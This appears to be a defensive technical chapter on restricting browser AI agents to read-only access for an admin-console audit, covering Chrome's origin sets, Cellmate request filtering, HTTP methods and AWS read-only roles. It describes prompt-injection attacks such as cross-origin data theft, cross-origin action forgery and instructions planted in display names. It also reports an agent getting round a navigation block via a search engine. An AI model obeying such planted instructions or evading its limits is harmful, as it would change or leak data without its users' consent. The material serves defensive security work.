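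*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, a design that limits the Gemini agent in Chrome to read-only access on some origins. Each session has a list of read-only origins, whose content the agent may read, and a list of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. If a page embeds a frame, such as an advertisement, from an origin on neither list, the model does not receive that frame.

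When the agent's planning model proposes a new origin, a gating function decides whether the task needs it. Prompt injection could corrupt this decision, so Google does not expose the gating function to untrusted web content. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each proposed action and can veto it. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the raw page.

The browser can refuse to act on any origin outside the sets, whatever the planning model outputs, so this exclusion is structural. But deciding which origins belong in the sets requires judgement, at least partly by a model. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) point out in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that Google has not made clear how it determines relevance or how well the decision withstands malicious input.

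In the dormant-accounts task, the console is relevant, so the gating function would have to put it on one of the lists. If the console's origin is read-only, the agent cannot press View. It might try to open a details page by requesting its address. But Parker also describes a check that restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones, to prevent the agent from leaking data in them. A page inside a private console would probably fail that check.

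If the origin is read-writable, the agent can press all three buttons. The console serves its viewing pages and its controls from the same origin, so a rule about origins cannot separate them. A rule about page addresses could not separate them either, because View and Suspend are on the same page. A site-level rule would work if the company published its account data on a separate site with no controls for changing anything, but few consoles come with such a site.

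Other products have the same limitation. In the browser built into Claude's desktop app, the user approves each site separately, including subdomains, and classifiers review Claude's clicks and typing on external pages. An administrator can turn off Claude's tools for external pages, but according to Anthropic, Claude then can't read those pages or act on them. Microsoft documents an even broader control for Copilot Studio, its product for building company agents, which lets an administrator switch off computer use for an entire environment.

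### What Chrome has shipped

Chrome's first release did not include the read-only list. Parker explains that Google started with a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set, and planned to adjust it after seeing how it affected users' tasks. In that version, users could block the agent from a site but could not give it read-only access.

Google's later statements do not show that this has changed. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) said that Google was "extending" Chrome's isolation of websites to limit an agent to relevant origins, but did not mention a separate read-only set.

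By the middle of 2026, the code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, turned on two protections by default, checks on navigation between origins and a prompt before the agent visits a sensitive site. A further check, which requires confirmation before the agent goes to any new origin, was off by default. Comments in the code show that this confirmation could come from either a server or the user. Google can change these defaults in the browser it distributes, so they are weak evidence of which settings users have.

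Companies have one firm control, which is to block an agent from particular websites. Google's guide for administrators, *Gemini in Chrome*, lists policies that allow or block auto browse at particular addresses. Auto browse is the feature through which Gemini carries out tasks on websites. A company could use these policies to block auto browse entirely on its user-administration console, but then Gemini couldn't use the feature to read the console for an audit.

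Meanwhile, Google has given the agent access to more accounts. Google now offers auto browse to eligible US customers of Workspace, its office suite, and suggests using it to create records in a customer database. *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (Sood, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Google's Gemini Spark assistant became able to use a person's signed-in accounts and saved credentials in Chrome.

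Berschadski assures companies that an agent cannot access data its employee is not authorised to see. This is a useful upper limit, but it does not help when the employee is an administrator with permission to suspend everyone in the table.

### The University of Washington study

Site-level limits also depend on the agent respecting the boundaries between sites. Browsers have long enforced these boundaries on ordinary web pages through the same-origin policy, under which a page from one origin cannot read or change a page from another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested whether agents in seven browsers preserve these boundaries.

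The researchers ran the tests in late January and early February 2026 on pages they had built. Each page contained a different fact about a fictional Alice. For example, the fact on an outer page was that she liked cats, and the fact in a frame embedded from another origin was that she liked horses. If the agent included horses when asked which animals Alice liked, it had read across the boundary between origins. The researchers used other pages to test whether the agent would enter text when the user asked, and whether it would obey instructions written on the page.

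Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded a behaviour as present if they saw it at least once. When an agent did not do as they asked, they tried at least three more times in fresh chats. They tested OpenAI's Atlas browser with and without its Agent Mode.

| Browser | Read frames from other origins | Entered text at the user's request | Entered text when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
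| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Atlas, no Agent Mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The four agents that read across origins could also act on pages. The researchers describe an attack on agents with both abilities, called cross-origin action forgery, in which a malicious page persuades the agent to fill in and submit a form on another site. An agent with the console open could encounter such an instruction when it consults an outside help page. The researchers did not carry out the full attack, but they concluded that it would be possible in Atlas, Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet if an attacker found a working prompt injection.

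The researchers demonstrated data theft in Atlas's Agent Mode. A page instructed the agent to summarise everything on it, including a frame from another origin, and to enter the summary in a form that automatically submitted it to the attacker. The attack also worked in reverse, with the embedded frame stealing data from the page around it. The three other agents resisted the study's simple injections, but the researchers had not tried to develop sophisticated ones.

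Claude for Chrome could also run JavaScript in the page and in embedded frames. A script can press a button without mouse or keyboard input, so removing an agent's clicks would achieve little if it could still run scripts. In one test, Claude used a script to alter the outer page on instructions from an embedded frame, though only after the user had explicitly agreed.

Firefox's AI Mode comes closest to an agent that can only read. When the user clicks a button to summarise the page, Firefox builds a prompt from the page's text and sends it to the chatbot, which cannot act on the page. This restriction was clearly part of the design, whereas in other browsers the researchers often could not tell whether an agent was unable to do something or had declined to do it. Because the agent cannot open anything either, a person using it for the dormant-accounts task would have to open all 400 details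 pages and press the button on each one.

The researchers gave the companies more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Google, Microsoft and Brave sent responses that the researchers called thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because the report lacked a complete prompt-injection attack. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared. The University of Washington later reported that Perplexity had also declined the report. It added that there was still no clear way to fix the problems without reducing what the browsers can do.

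The results describe browsers from early 2026, which the companies have since updated. A more recent paper, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), introduces a benchmark for such violations and finds that agentic browsers still frequently moved data between origins, even when nobody was attacking them. It also presents SOPGuard, a defence built into the open-source browser BrowserOS, and reports that it enforces the policy effectively with little loss of usefulness and a small delay.

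Better enforcement between origins would protect the console from instructions on other websites, but not from instructions in its own contents. An instruction planted in a display name has the same origin as the Suspend button, so enforcement between origins would not stop the agent from following it and clicking the button.

### Asking a person to confirm

When an agent needs to click on a site that also has dangerous buttons, products resort to asking the user. According to Parker, Chrome asks before the agent signs in with a saved password or visits a sensitive site on a fixed list, such as a bank's. Before purchases, messages and other consequential actions, the agent "will try to pause" for permission or hand the step to the user. The first two checks follow definite rules, but the third requires software to classify an action as consequential.

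For developers who build their own agents, Google's safety system can label a proposed action as requiring confirmation. The developer's program must then ask the user and drop the action if the user refuses. The label doesn't block the action, so a program that ignores it will perform the click.

Neither arrangement guarantees a prompt before a password reset. Berschadski's examples of critical steps are finalising a contract, submitting a financial transaction and sending a mass email. Software might well treat a suspension as a critical step too, but an administrator would need to test this on the actual console.

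The administrator could instead require confirmation for every click, but the dormant-accounts task would produce 400 prompts for View alone. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people do not reliably notice or act on warnings, and that frequent permission requests make their behaviour less secure. Someone who has approved View 200 times is unlikely to look closely at the next request.

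Asking the user to approve only Suspend and Reset password would be much less tiring, but the program would have to determine which button lies under the pointer rather than rely on the model's description of the click. If the model tries to open an account but gives the coordinates of the Suspend button, its approval request will describe a harmless step, the user will approve it, and the program will press Suspend.

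During an audit, a program that can reliably identify the Suspend button can refuse the click without asking anyone, because approving it would never be right. Refusing is also the only sensible default for a job that runs overnight, when nobody is there to answer.

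## Filtering the web requests that clicks produce: Cellmate

When the agent clicks Suspend and confirms, the browser must send a web request to the console's server before the account is suspended. A program that inspects this request can stop the suspension without working out which button the agent clicked.

Cellmate, a research prototype for agents that work in a web browser, enforces its restrictions on the web requests that clicks produce. A click has no fixed meaning, but the request that follows is much more specific (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025, *CELLMATE*).

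### What a request contains

Browsers send requests to servers using HTTP, the Hypertext Transfer Protocol. Each request has a method, such as GET or POST, and an address. Many also have a body, which carries data such as form fields. On the imaginary console, `GET /users/417/details` could fetch the details page for account 417 and `POST /users/417/suspend` suspend the account.

The console would normally receive the same request however the agent pressed the button, so one filter can cover all the substitutes for `left_click`. The filter can also allow View and block Suspend on the same site, which Chrome's Agent Origin Sets cannot do.

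In a preliminary experiment, Meng and colleagues blocked an agent from navigating directly to the website Hacker News, but the agent got around this limit on its actions by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result. Both routes send a request to Hacker News, so a filter on requests can block both.

A filter at a much lower level would have too little information. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which describes a defence for coding agents, explains that at the operating-system level a web request is only a connection to a numerical address and port, usually with encrypted contents, so installing a software package looks the same as sending stolen data to an attacker. AgentBouncer therefore forces all outside traffic through a proxy, an intermediary program that can examine each request's method, address and body. Desktop programs that work without web requests have no such layer to filter.

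### The agent sitemap

Filtering still requires a way to identify which requests matter on a particular site. Cellmate uses an agent sitemap, a file that maps requests to named actions. Each entry contains the action's name, a description in ordinary language, and the method, address pattern and, if necessary, body pattern of the matching requests. An entry can also specify values that a rule uses, such as the total price of an order, and where to find them.

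For the user-administration page, the sitemap could have four entries. An asterisk stands for the part of the address that varies.

| Named action | Method | Address on admin.example.com |
|---|---|---|
| `ListAccounts` | GET | `/users?page=*` |
| `ViewAccount` | GET | `/users/*/details` |
| `ResetPassword` | POST | `/users/*/reset-password` |
| `SuspendAccount` | POST | `/users/*/suspend` |

Meng and colleagues expect a site's developers to write the sitemap and publish it at a standard address. They compare the effort to writing documentation for an API. For their tests, they wrote a sitemap by hand for GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, covering 51 operations on projects. The researchers could work through the list of routes in GitLab's open source code, which connects each kind of request to the code that handles it.

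### Policies and approval

A Cellmate policy can allow a set of named actions, deny them, or allow them under a condition. In the paper's shopping example, a conditional policy lets an agent place an Amazon order only if the total does not exceed a maximum, such as $50.

The dormant-accounts task needs just one policy:

```json
{
  "name": "read_accounts",
  "effect": "allow",
  "actions": ["ListAccounts", "ViewAccount"],
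  "description": "View the user table and account details."
}
```

Before the agent starts, Cellmate combines the policies for each site into a single composite policy:

```json
{
  "domain": "admin.example.com",
  "selected_policies": { "read_accounts": {} },
  "allowed_domains": ["static.example.com"]
}
```

The last line lets the page load images and scripts from a second server. Nothing in either file permits `ResetPassword` or `SuspendAccount`.

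An administrator can write and choose such policies directly. For ordinary users, Cellmate uses a language model to choose from a library that the site's developers or another trusted party prepared. The model first identifies the websites the task names. For each site, it picks the smallest set of policies sufficient for the task and fills in values such as the $50 limit. The model receives only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so instructions planted in a web page cannot influence the choice.

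Meng and colleagues require the policies for a site to form a partial order, in which one policy ranks below another if the actions it allows are a subset of the other's. This ordering does not always identify a single smallest policy for a task. For example, a policy that allows {`ListAccounts`, `ViewAccount`} and one that allows {`ViewAccount`, `ResetPassword`} both cover a task that needs only `ViewAccount`, but neither set contains the other. A policy author can avoid the problem by also providing a policy for `ViewAccount` alone.

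The user then sees the selected policies in a dialog, can adjust them, and approves them once for the whole task. The permissions stay fixed until the user changes them. Approving once is far less tiring than approving 400 clicks on View, but the user has to notice any unnecessary permission at the start. If the request doesn't name a website, Cellmate grants no access, so "List the dormant accounts" would need to be "List the dormant accounts on admin.example.com".

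### What happens to a wrong click

Cellmate runs as a Chrome extension. It turns the approved policies into a table of permitted and refused requests, then intercepts each request the agent's browser session makes and looks it up in the table.

Suppose the agent aims for View in the row for account 417 but hits Reset password. The browser prepares `POST /users/417/reset-password`, but the extension finds no permission for the request and blocks it before it leaves the browser, so the old password still works. If the agent hits Suspend, the confirmation dialog may open, because the page can display it without contacting the server. If the agent then confirms, the extension blocks the resulting request.

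The agent may not realise what happened. Some web pages update the display before the server replies, so the table could briefly label the account "Suspended" although its status has not changed. An agent that trusts the screenshot might report a suspension that never happened. If the agent clicks View in the wrong row, Cellmate will allow the request because reading any account is permitted. The agent may then record one person's last sign-in under another person's name.

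The extension protects the console only while the agent's traffic passes through it. Meng and colleagues assume that the agent can act only within web pages and cannot change browser settings, read local files or open developer tools, and that no other extension interferes with requests. A computer-use agent that controls a whole desktop violates the first assumption, because it could switch off the extension or open a different browser. Companies can lock Chrome's settings centrally or build the filter into the browser, which requires maintaining a modified version. AgentBouncer also covers a second browser, because it blocks direct outside connections so that traffic can leave only through the proxy.

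### How often models choose the right policies

Meng and colleagues tested policy selection on 209 tasks for shopping, travel and version-control sites. They adapted the tasks from the WebBench benchmark, adding realistic limits such as a maximum price. Two researchers independently labelled each task with the smallest set of policies sufficient for it, then resolved their disagreements. The table gives the number of tasks for which each model chose exactly that set.

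| Type of site | Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 149 | 144 | 145 | 148 |
| Travel | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
| Version control | 24 | 23 | 24 | 23 |
| All | 209 | 201 (96.2%) | 204 (97.6%) | 207 (99.0%) |

The lowest result for any type of site was 94.4%, for GPT-5.1 on travel. Models did worse when they also had to supply values for conditional rules. On the 32 retail tasks with such values, Gemini got everything right in 26, GPT-5.1 in 27 and Claude in 31. When a model got a task wrong, it had often left out a value that the task only implied, such as a quantity of one.

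Models made different kinds of errors when choosing policies. When asked to put a sofa costing less than $300 on a wishlist, a model selected a shopping cart policy with a price limit. In another attempt, a model asked to create a list and then rename it included permission to create but not to rename. Models also sometimes granted extra permissions, for example by assuming that a user creating a code repository would also want to configure optional settings.

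For read-only access, these errors have very different consequences. If the model omits `ViewAccount`, the audit stops and someone notices, but if it adds `SuspendAccount`, the audit appears to work normally while the agent has a permission it should not have. The accuracy figures combine both errors, so readers cannot tell from them how often a model granted too much. A company that runs the same audit every month can have an administrator write the policy once instead of relying on a model.

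### Twelve scripted attacks

To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues used the GitLab part of WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents. This part has two legitimate tasks, commenting on an issue (a report of a bug or request) and upvoting it. It also has 12 attacker goals, including deleting a project, stealing access tokens and adding the attacker as a collaborator.

WASP's own injections were too weak to test a defence properly. When the researchers repeated the benchmark, the attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models. They therefore assumed the attacker already had full control of the agent, and wrote a script for each attack goal that carried out the necessary steps in the browser. Cellmate chose the correct policies for both legitimate tasks, and with those policies active it blocked all 12 scripts.

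This is good evidence that the filter works on requests it recognises. A strength of the test is that it used scripts, which didn't have to be persuaded, so the result for these 12 requests doesn't depend on how well a model resists injection or how clever the planted message is.

The test cannot provide a general success rate because all 12 goals required actions that the active policies excluded, the researchers wrote the sitemap, and the test used only one website. The scripts followed fixed steps and did not look for an unlisted request that would have the same effect, as an attacker who knew about the filter would. The study also did not measure how many legitimate tasks an agent can still complete with Cellmate running, so it does not show whether strict policies would break ordinary pages.

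Cellmate slows browsing too little to be a serious obstacle. A sequence of 11 page navigations on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without Cellmate, on average over 30 trials. It took 14.94 seconds (7.25% longer) with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.02 seconds (15% longer) with 300. At the same delay per page, opening 400 account pages would take between 37 and 76 seconds longer, which is little compared with the time the model needs to choose 400 clicks.

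### Safe methods in the HTTP standard

An administrator without a sitemap might try the simpler rule of allowing GET requests and blocking everything else. HTTP already makes a similar distinction. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), also known as RFC 9110, defines a method as safe if its defined meaning is "essentially read-only", so that the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET is safe, as are HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE, which return information about a page or a connection, but POST, PUT and DELETE are not.

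The distinction between safe and unsafe methods lets search engines follow links and browsers load pages in advance without risking damage. According to the standard, it also lets software restrict the automated use of unsafe methods when processing untrusted content, a situation much like that of an agent in a console.

But the definition concerns what the client asks for and does not guarantee what the server does. Fielding notes, for example, that a server may add every request to a log file, or charge an advertiser when someone clicks an advertisement. A log entry is acceptable during an audit, and the security team will probably want one, but it might not be acceptable for a details page to mark a warning as read when someone opens it.

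Some sites violate the standard by letting an ordinary GET request trigger an action. The standard gives `page?do=delete` as an example of such an address and requires the site's owner to disable the action for safe methods. A filter in the browser cannot detect whether the owner has done so.

### GET requests that can replace POST

A related problem arises when a server accepts a change by either GET or POST. Golinelli, Hannachi and Crispo (2026), in *When POST Becomes GET*, looked for this behaviour on the 10,000 most popular websites. Their program visited each site without signing in and recorded the POST requests that pages and buttons produced. It then moved the data from the body of each request into the address, sent the result as a GET request, and compared the two responses. To exclude pages that return the same response regardless of the data, it also sent a GET request without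 the data.

They found at least one interchangeable request on 407 sites, which is 4.1% of all the sites and 14.9% of the 2,734 on which the program could replay a request. One cause is that some web frameworks combine data from the address and the body, so the developer's code treats both the same way.

These figures do not show how many consoles are unsafe. As Golinelli and colleagues stress, matching responses do not prove that either request changed anything, and a search page may accept both methods on purpose. Their program also never entered an administrator's account. Still, the study found seven cases on two sites where the server weakened a real defence by rejecting a POST request with an invalid security token but accepting the equivalent GET request with the same token.

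On the user-administration page, a rule that blocks only `POST /users/*/suspend` would miss a suspension sent as `GET /users/417/suspend`, if the server accepts it. Default deny blocks that request unless a permitted pattern matches it, so the administrator has to write those patterns carefully. If `ViewAccount` had the pattern `/users/*` instead of `/users/*/details`, and the asterisk could match any text, the policy would treat the GET request as viewing an account and allow it.

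### Consoles that read through POST

The simple rule also blocks some harmless reading. When a table has many filters, the search may be too long for a URL, so the console sends it in the body of a POST request. If the rule blocks all POST requests, the agent sees an empty table.

Fielding allows for software that knows a particular POST request is safe, but that knowledge has to come from the site's design or configuration. Agent sitemaps can supply it. An entry that lists `POST /users/search` under the name `SearchAccounts` would let the administrator permit only the search.

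A recent addition to HTTP may eventually make this easier. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a method that carries a body like POST but is safe like GET. It became a standard in June 2026 and, according to InfoQ (2026), is the first new standard method since 2010. A console that used QUERY for searches and POST only for changes would be much simpler to filter, but vendors would first have to rewrite their consoles. Filtering would also still depend on the server handling QUERY requests without making changes, as it does for GET.

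GraphQL, a widely used language for requesting data from a server, is harder to filter because a GraphQL service usually has a single address, such as `/graphql`, and the request body specifies the action. Looking up a user's last sign-in and suspending the account might both appear as `POST /graphql`. The first body would contain a query, such as `user(id: 417) { lastSignIn }`, and the second a mutation (GraphQL's term for a change), such as `suspendUser(id: 417)`.

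Cellmate's format can match on the request body, although its published Amazon entries leave that field empty. Checking the body for the word "mutation" would be a poor filter, because a body can define several operations and indicate separately which one to run, and some services send only a short identifier for an operation stored on the server. A safer filter would permit only exact queries that the administrator has examined. As with GET, it would still rely on the server's developers not having written a query with side effects.

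### WebSockets

Some pages, often chat programs and live dashboards, open a WebSocket, a lasting connection over which the browser and the server exchange messages without a new HTTP request for each one. The connection normally begins with a GET request, so a rule that allows safe methods would let it open, and a command to suspend an account could then travel over it unchecked.

Meng and colleagues leave WebSockets to future work because the messages often use application-specific formats and some are not text. For an audit, an administrator could block the request that opens the WebSocket connection and check whether the console still displays its accounts. If the console needs the connection to display them, Cellmate cannot make the console read-only.

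### Incomplete sitemaps

A sitemap can omit a request because its author overlooked it or because the vendor added a feature later. Under default deny, the omission breaks part of the page, whereas under default allow it can leave a way to suspend accounts. Default deny also means that an auditor needs entries only for requests that read data.

The paper emphasizes default deny but doesn't make clear whether Cellmate refuses every request missing from a permitted site's sitemap. Cellmate does refuse requests to unrelated websites. But when a permitted site's sitemap is incomplete or incorrect, Meng and colleagues write that Cellmate "falls back to the status quo", which implies that some unlisted requests go through. They also insist that a sitemap must contain all of a site's security-relevant actions, which would hardly matter if the filter refused everything else. An administrator should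 therefore test whether the filter blocks a harmless change on a test account after its entry is removed from the sitemap.

Another difficulty is obtaining sitemaps. Meng and colleagues argue that websites already publish similar files, such as Content Security Policy, which tells browsers what content a site's pages may load. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, draws the opposite conclusion from Content Security Policy because sites have adopted it slowly and incompletely. Iqbal's defence for web agents therefore works out what each page element can do from the page itself.

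On the open web, Iqbal's scepticism seems justified. Without an approved sitemap, a filter of this type can do little more than restrict which sites the agent contacts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks that push an agent onto a harmful branch of an approved plan, describes a later system that uses a modified version of Cellmate's filter and has this same limit. To supply missing sitemaps, the researchers built a tool that crawls a site and generates a candidate sitemap. Their system ties the user's approval to a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, so any later change requires a new approval.

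A company has an easier task with one console of its own and doesn't need to wait for the vendor. An administrator can perform the audit once by hand, record the requests, and list the ones that fetch accounts. The list will need checking whenever the vendor updates the console, but under default deny, people will usually notice an outdated list because it blocks a page.

### Harm through permitted actions

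Cellmate checks whether a request is allowed, not why the agent made it or where its contents came from. If a policy permits comments on GitLab, a hijacked agent can post an abusive comment or one that contains a secret. In an example from *SPIDES* (2026), an instruction planted in a direct message tells an agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile on the same social network. An agent with permission to read messages and edit the profile could do this using only permitted requests.

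The `read_accounts` policy avoids most such cases because it allows no editing. A planted instruction could still lead the agent to open records unrelated to the audit, or to give false dates in its report. If the administrator later adds permission to email the finished list, the agent could also email anything else it has read.

Repetition can also turn a permitted action into a harmful one. A rule that limits each order to $50 would allow two orders of $49. Cellmate can count matching requests and enforce a maximum, so a policy can permit one order below $50 and refuse the next. An administrator could use the same counter to stop an agent after it has opened 400 details pages.

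### Conditions based on outdated page values

Conditional rules bring back some of the dependence on the screen that request filtering was meant to remove. For example, the total price of an Amazon order appears on the checkout page but not in the request that places the order. Cellmate therefore inserts a script into the page to watch the relevant element and report its value. Cellmate stores the latest value because the page may be gone by the time the extension evaluates the rule.

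The stored value can be out of date. Suppose the limit is $50 and a cart contains one $45 item. The agent changes the quantity to two and immediately places the order. If the page still displays $45 when the extension checks, the rule approves a $90 purchase. Agents that send several actions in one batch are especially likely to act this quickly.

Meng and colleagues require each action to wait until all effects of the previous one are complete. This generally needs help from the website. Amazon, for example, disables the checkout button while it recalculates the total. For other sites, the researchers put a small proxy between the agent and the browser to slow down rapid changes. This fixed delay makes an outdated value less likely but can't rule one out when a server is slow to respond.

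A condition can also use a value from the wrong object. After the audit, a company might permit the agent to suspend an account only if its details page shows no sign-in for 90 days. The agent could open the page for account 417, which is dormant, and then press Suspend for account 418 in the table. A carelessly written condition would use the date stored from 417's page to allow the suspension of 418. The rule has to confirm that the date and the request refer to the same account. The console's server could make this check more reliably, because it has the date in its database. The read-only policy has no conditions, so it avoids both problems.

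### Permission manifests

A website can also publish rules for agents without being able to enforce them. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file called `agent-permissions.json`, modelled on robots.txt, the file that websites use to tell search engines which pages not to crawl. The file contains rules about elements on a page, guidelines in ordinary language, and links to any API the site's owner would prefer agents to use.

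A rule to exclude two of the buttons in the user table could be as short as this:

```json
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": ".suspend, .reset-password",
  "allowed": false
}
```

The selector identifies elements by labels in the page's code, as a style sheet does. Other rules can limit how often an agent clicks something or require a person's confirmation.

Marro and colleagues deliberately do not prescribe how to enforce the file. They argue that small websites would lack the resources for a demanding system, and that enforcement methods will change faster than the format should. They expect well-behaved agents to comply, as the major search engines do with robots.txt, so that websites can concentrate on blocking the rest. But many data scrapers ignore robots.txt, and an agent could ignore a manifest just as easily.

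The element rules can nevertheless become a structural exclusion if the agent's developer enforces them. Marro and colleagues provide a Python library that can check each action against the manifest before the browser performs it, and block it if it is forbidden. This check happens when the agent tries to press a button, before there is a web request for Cellmate to check. It would have to cover every method of pressing that button, including the keyboard, and every other button with the same effect. *AC4A* (2026) presents another system that works on page elements. With read permission only, its agent can see a list of past games, but a dark box covers each delete button. An advantage of this approach is that the agent can see the control is unavailable before trying to use it.

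Guidelines in ordinary language, such as one saying that agents must not send direct messages to users, work differently. The library passes them to the model as part of its prompt, so they have the same weakness as any other written instruction. They also give a malicious site another place to plant instructions, and Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted input.

Even with strict enforcement, a manifest would not suit the dormant-accounts task well. It states the site owner's rules for agents in general, whereas the audit needs a limit for one task. If a company uses one agent to list dormant accounts and another to suspend them, a rule against pressing Suspend would stop the second agent from doing its job. Marro and colleagues mention rules for different classes of user as a possible extension. Cellmate can already give the two agents different policies for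 the same console, because it attaches the policy to the browser session.

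## Read-only accounts enforced by the console's own service

Cellmate needs a sitemap to work out what a request will do, and it has no effect on an agent that opens a different browser. Checking permissions on the console's server avoids both problems, because the server carries out each request, so it can check the operation directly, and it receives requests from every browser. If the console offers an account that can view users but not change them, signing the agent in with that account is usually the simplest way to make the dormant-accounts audit read-only.

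### How a server decides

Most consoles control access through roles. Each identity, whether a person's or an agent's, has one or more roles, and each role is a set of permissions for particular operations. For the user-administration page, a role called Account viewer might contain `accounts.list` and `accounts.view`. The Administrator role would also contain `accounts.resetPassword` and `accounts.suspend`.

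According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, Amazon's cloud service first authenticates whoever is making a request. It then uses the information in the request to find and evaluate the policies that apply. AWS denies requests by default, and an explicit deny in a policy overrides any allow.

A company can add further policies that cap what a role permits. Leaving aside policies attached to individual resources, the result is

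allowed = (R ∩ B ∩ S ∩ O) − D

where R is the set of operations the role permits, B is a limit on that role (a permission boundary), S is a limit on one session, O is a limit on the whole organisation, and D is everything explicitly denied. Introducing a limit can shrink the result but never enlarge it. A security team can therefore cap an agent's permissions even if someone else wrote the role carelessly.

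### One click on Suspend

Suppose the agent signs in as `audit-agent`, which has only the Account viewer role, and mistakes Suspend for View in the row for account 417.

1. The page opens its confirmation dialog and the agent confirms. The browser sends `POST /users/417/suspend`, along with the cookie that proves the sign-in.
2. The server looks up the cookie and finds that the request comes from `audit-agent`.
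3. It matches the request to an operation, suspending account 417, which requires `accounts.suspend`.
4. It looks up the permissions of `audit-agent` and finds only `accounts.list` and `accounts.view`. Nothing allows the suspension, so the server refuses it, even without an explicit deny.
5. It returns status 403, the HTTP code for a forbidden request, and account 417 stays active.

The server allows or refuses each request based on the account's identity and the requested operation. It does not use the position of the click, the label on the button or the model's reasons, so it refuses a forbidden operation whatever caused the click.

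The refusal also applies outside the browser. An April 2026 AWS guide to agent permissions gives the example of a role without permission to delete objects from S3, AWS's file storage service. An agent using that role cannot delete them through a command shell or a tool server. But the restriction applies only to that account, so it doesn't help if the agent finds a more powerful credential, as the agent at PocketOS did.

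A read-only account also depends on the server checking permissions for every operation. Some applications hide buttons from users who lack permission but still carry out the request if it arrives. If an administrator signs in as `audit-agent` and sees no Suspend button, that is therefore only weak evidence that the account can't suspend users. A better test is to copy a suspension request for a test user from an administrator's browser, send it with the agent's session, and confirm that the server refuses and the user is still active. The same test should cover the bulk-edit page and any other feature that can suspend accounts.

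### What AWS counts as reading

AWS maintains a ready-made policy called ReadOnlyAccess for people who need to view everything in a company's AWS account. AWS describes it as permission to list, get and describe resources, without functions such as create or delete. The description warns that it also gives access to the data in storage services. The May 2026 version of AWS's *ReadOnlyAccess* includes these permissions:

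| Permission | What an agent could do with it |
|---|---|
| `s3:Get*` | Download stored files, including any backups or customer exports |
| `dynamodb:Scan` | Read every record in a database table |
| `ssm:Get*` | Read application settings, which sometimes include passwords |
| `codecommit:GitPull` | Download source code |
| `codeartifact:GetAuthorizationToken` | Obtain a token for a company's store of software packages |
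| `sqs:Receive*` | Take messages from a queue, which hides them from other programs for a while |
| `config:Deliver*` | Make AWS write a snapshot of the account's configuration to storage |

The policy omits permission to read secret values in Secrets Manager, AWS's dedicated store for passwords and keys. But this doesn't protect a password that a company keeps in an ordinary file or setting.

The last two rows are not strictly read-only, because they affect what the system stores or does. Programs use a queue to hand jobs to one another. When a program receives a message, the queue temporarily hides it so that no other program processes the same job. An agent that reads a message about a customer's order could therefore delay the order. Alestic's *AWS IAM "ReadOnlyAccess" Managed Policy Is Missing Features* (2015) objected that the permission to receive messages did not belong in a read-only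 role, but the role still includes it more than ten years later.

AWS also offers a narrower policy, ViewOnlyAccess, which lets users see lists of resources and basic information about them but not their contents. It would suit an inventory of a company's databases. An audit that needs more detail would require a broader or custom policy. AWS recommends custom policies as the most secure choice and acknowledges that its ready-made policies do not provide least privilege.

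A company can also keep ReadOnlyAccess and add explicit denies for sensitive data, as Astra's *Restricting ReadOnlyAccess for Sensitive AWS Resources* suggests to customers whose AWS accounts Astra assesses. Such a list is easy to get wrong. If an administrator denies only `dynamodb:Scan`, the agent can still read the same records through `dynamodb:Query`, `dynamodb:Get*`, `dynamodb:BatchGet*` or `dynamodb:PartiQLSelect`, all of which ReadOnlyAccess allows. Denying access to the whole service is safer, as is starting from an empty policy and adding what the audit needs.

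The contents of AWS's *ReadOnlyAccess* policy also change. It was at version 185 on 18 May 2026 and had reached version 188 by 21 July. AWS updates it to cover new services, but an agent can thereby gain permissions that nobody at the company has reviewed. A company can use a fixed copy instead, but AWS will not update the copy, so newer parts of the console may fail to load.

### Microsoft's Global Reader

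Microsoft's closest equivalent is Global Reader, a role in its identity service, Entra ID. Microsoft lists it as the least privileged role for reading all configuration. Microsoft's *Understand roles in Azure Active Directory*, which uses the service's former name, says the role applies in all Microsoft 365 services.

This breadth is convenient for an auditor examining a whole company, but the dormant-accounts agent needs only names and sign-in dates. With Global Reader, it could also read administrative settings for email, file sharing and security. An attacker who controlled the agent through a planted instruction could use these settings to learn which protections the company has and where the gaps are.

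A read-only role does not keep this information private. In the usual screenshot loop, an image of every page the agent opens goes to the company that runs the model. If the agent can also send email or fill in a form elsewhere, it can pass on what it has read. Reading can also lead to changes, because a password in an application's settings may open an account without read-only limits.

An administrator choosing a role therefore has to consider what the agent could see as well as what it could change. For the dormant-accounts task, the best role would give access to only one page of one console.

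### A separate account for the agent

Many agents run with whatever access is already set up on the machine. AWS warns that developers often let agents use the developers' own administrator roles. These roles are broad because a person is expected to recognise live systems and think before deleting anything. An agent with the same role can make thousands of requests in seconds. AWS recommends separate roles for agents, with fewer permissions than the equivalent human roles.

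For the audit, the company creates the account `audit-agent` and signs it in through a browser profile with no saved administrator passwords. The company can then see in the logs which actions came from the agent, and can disable the agent's account without locking out the administrator.

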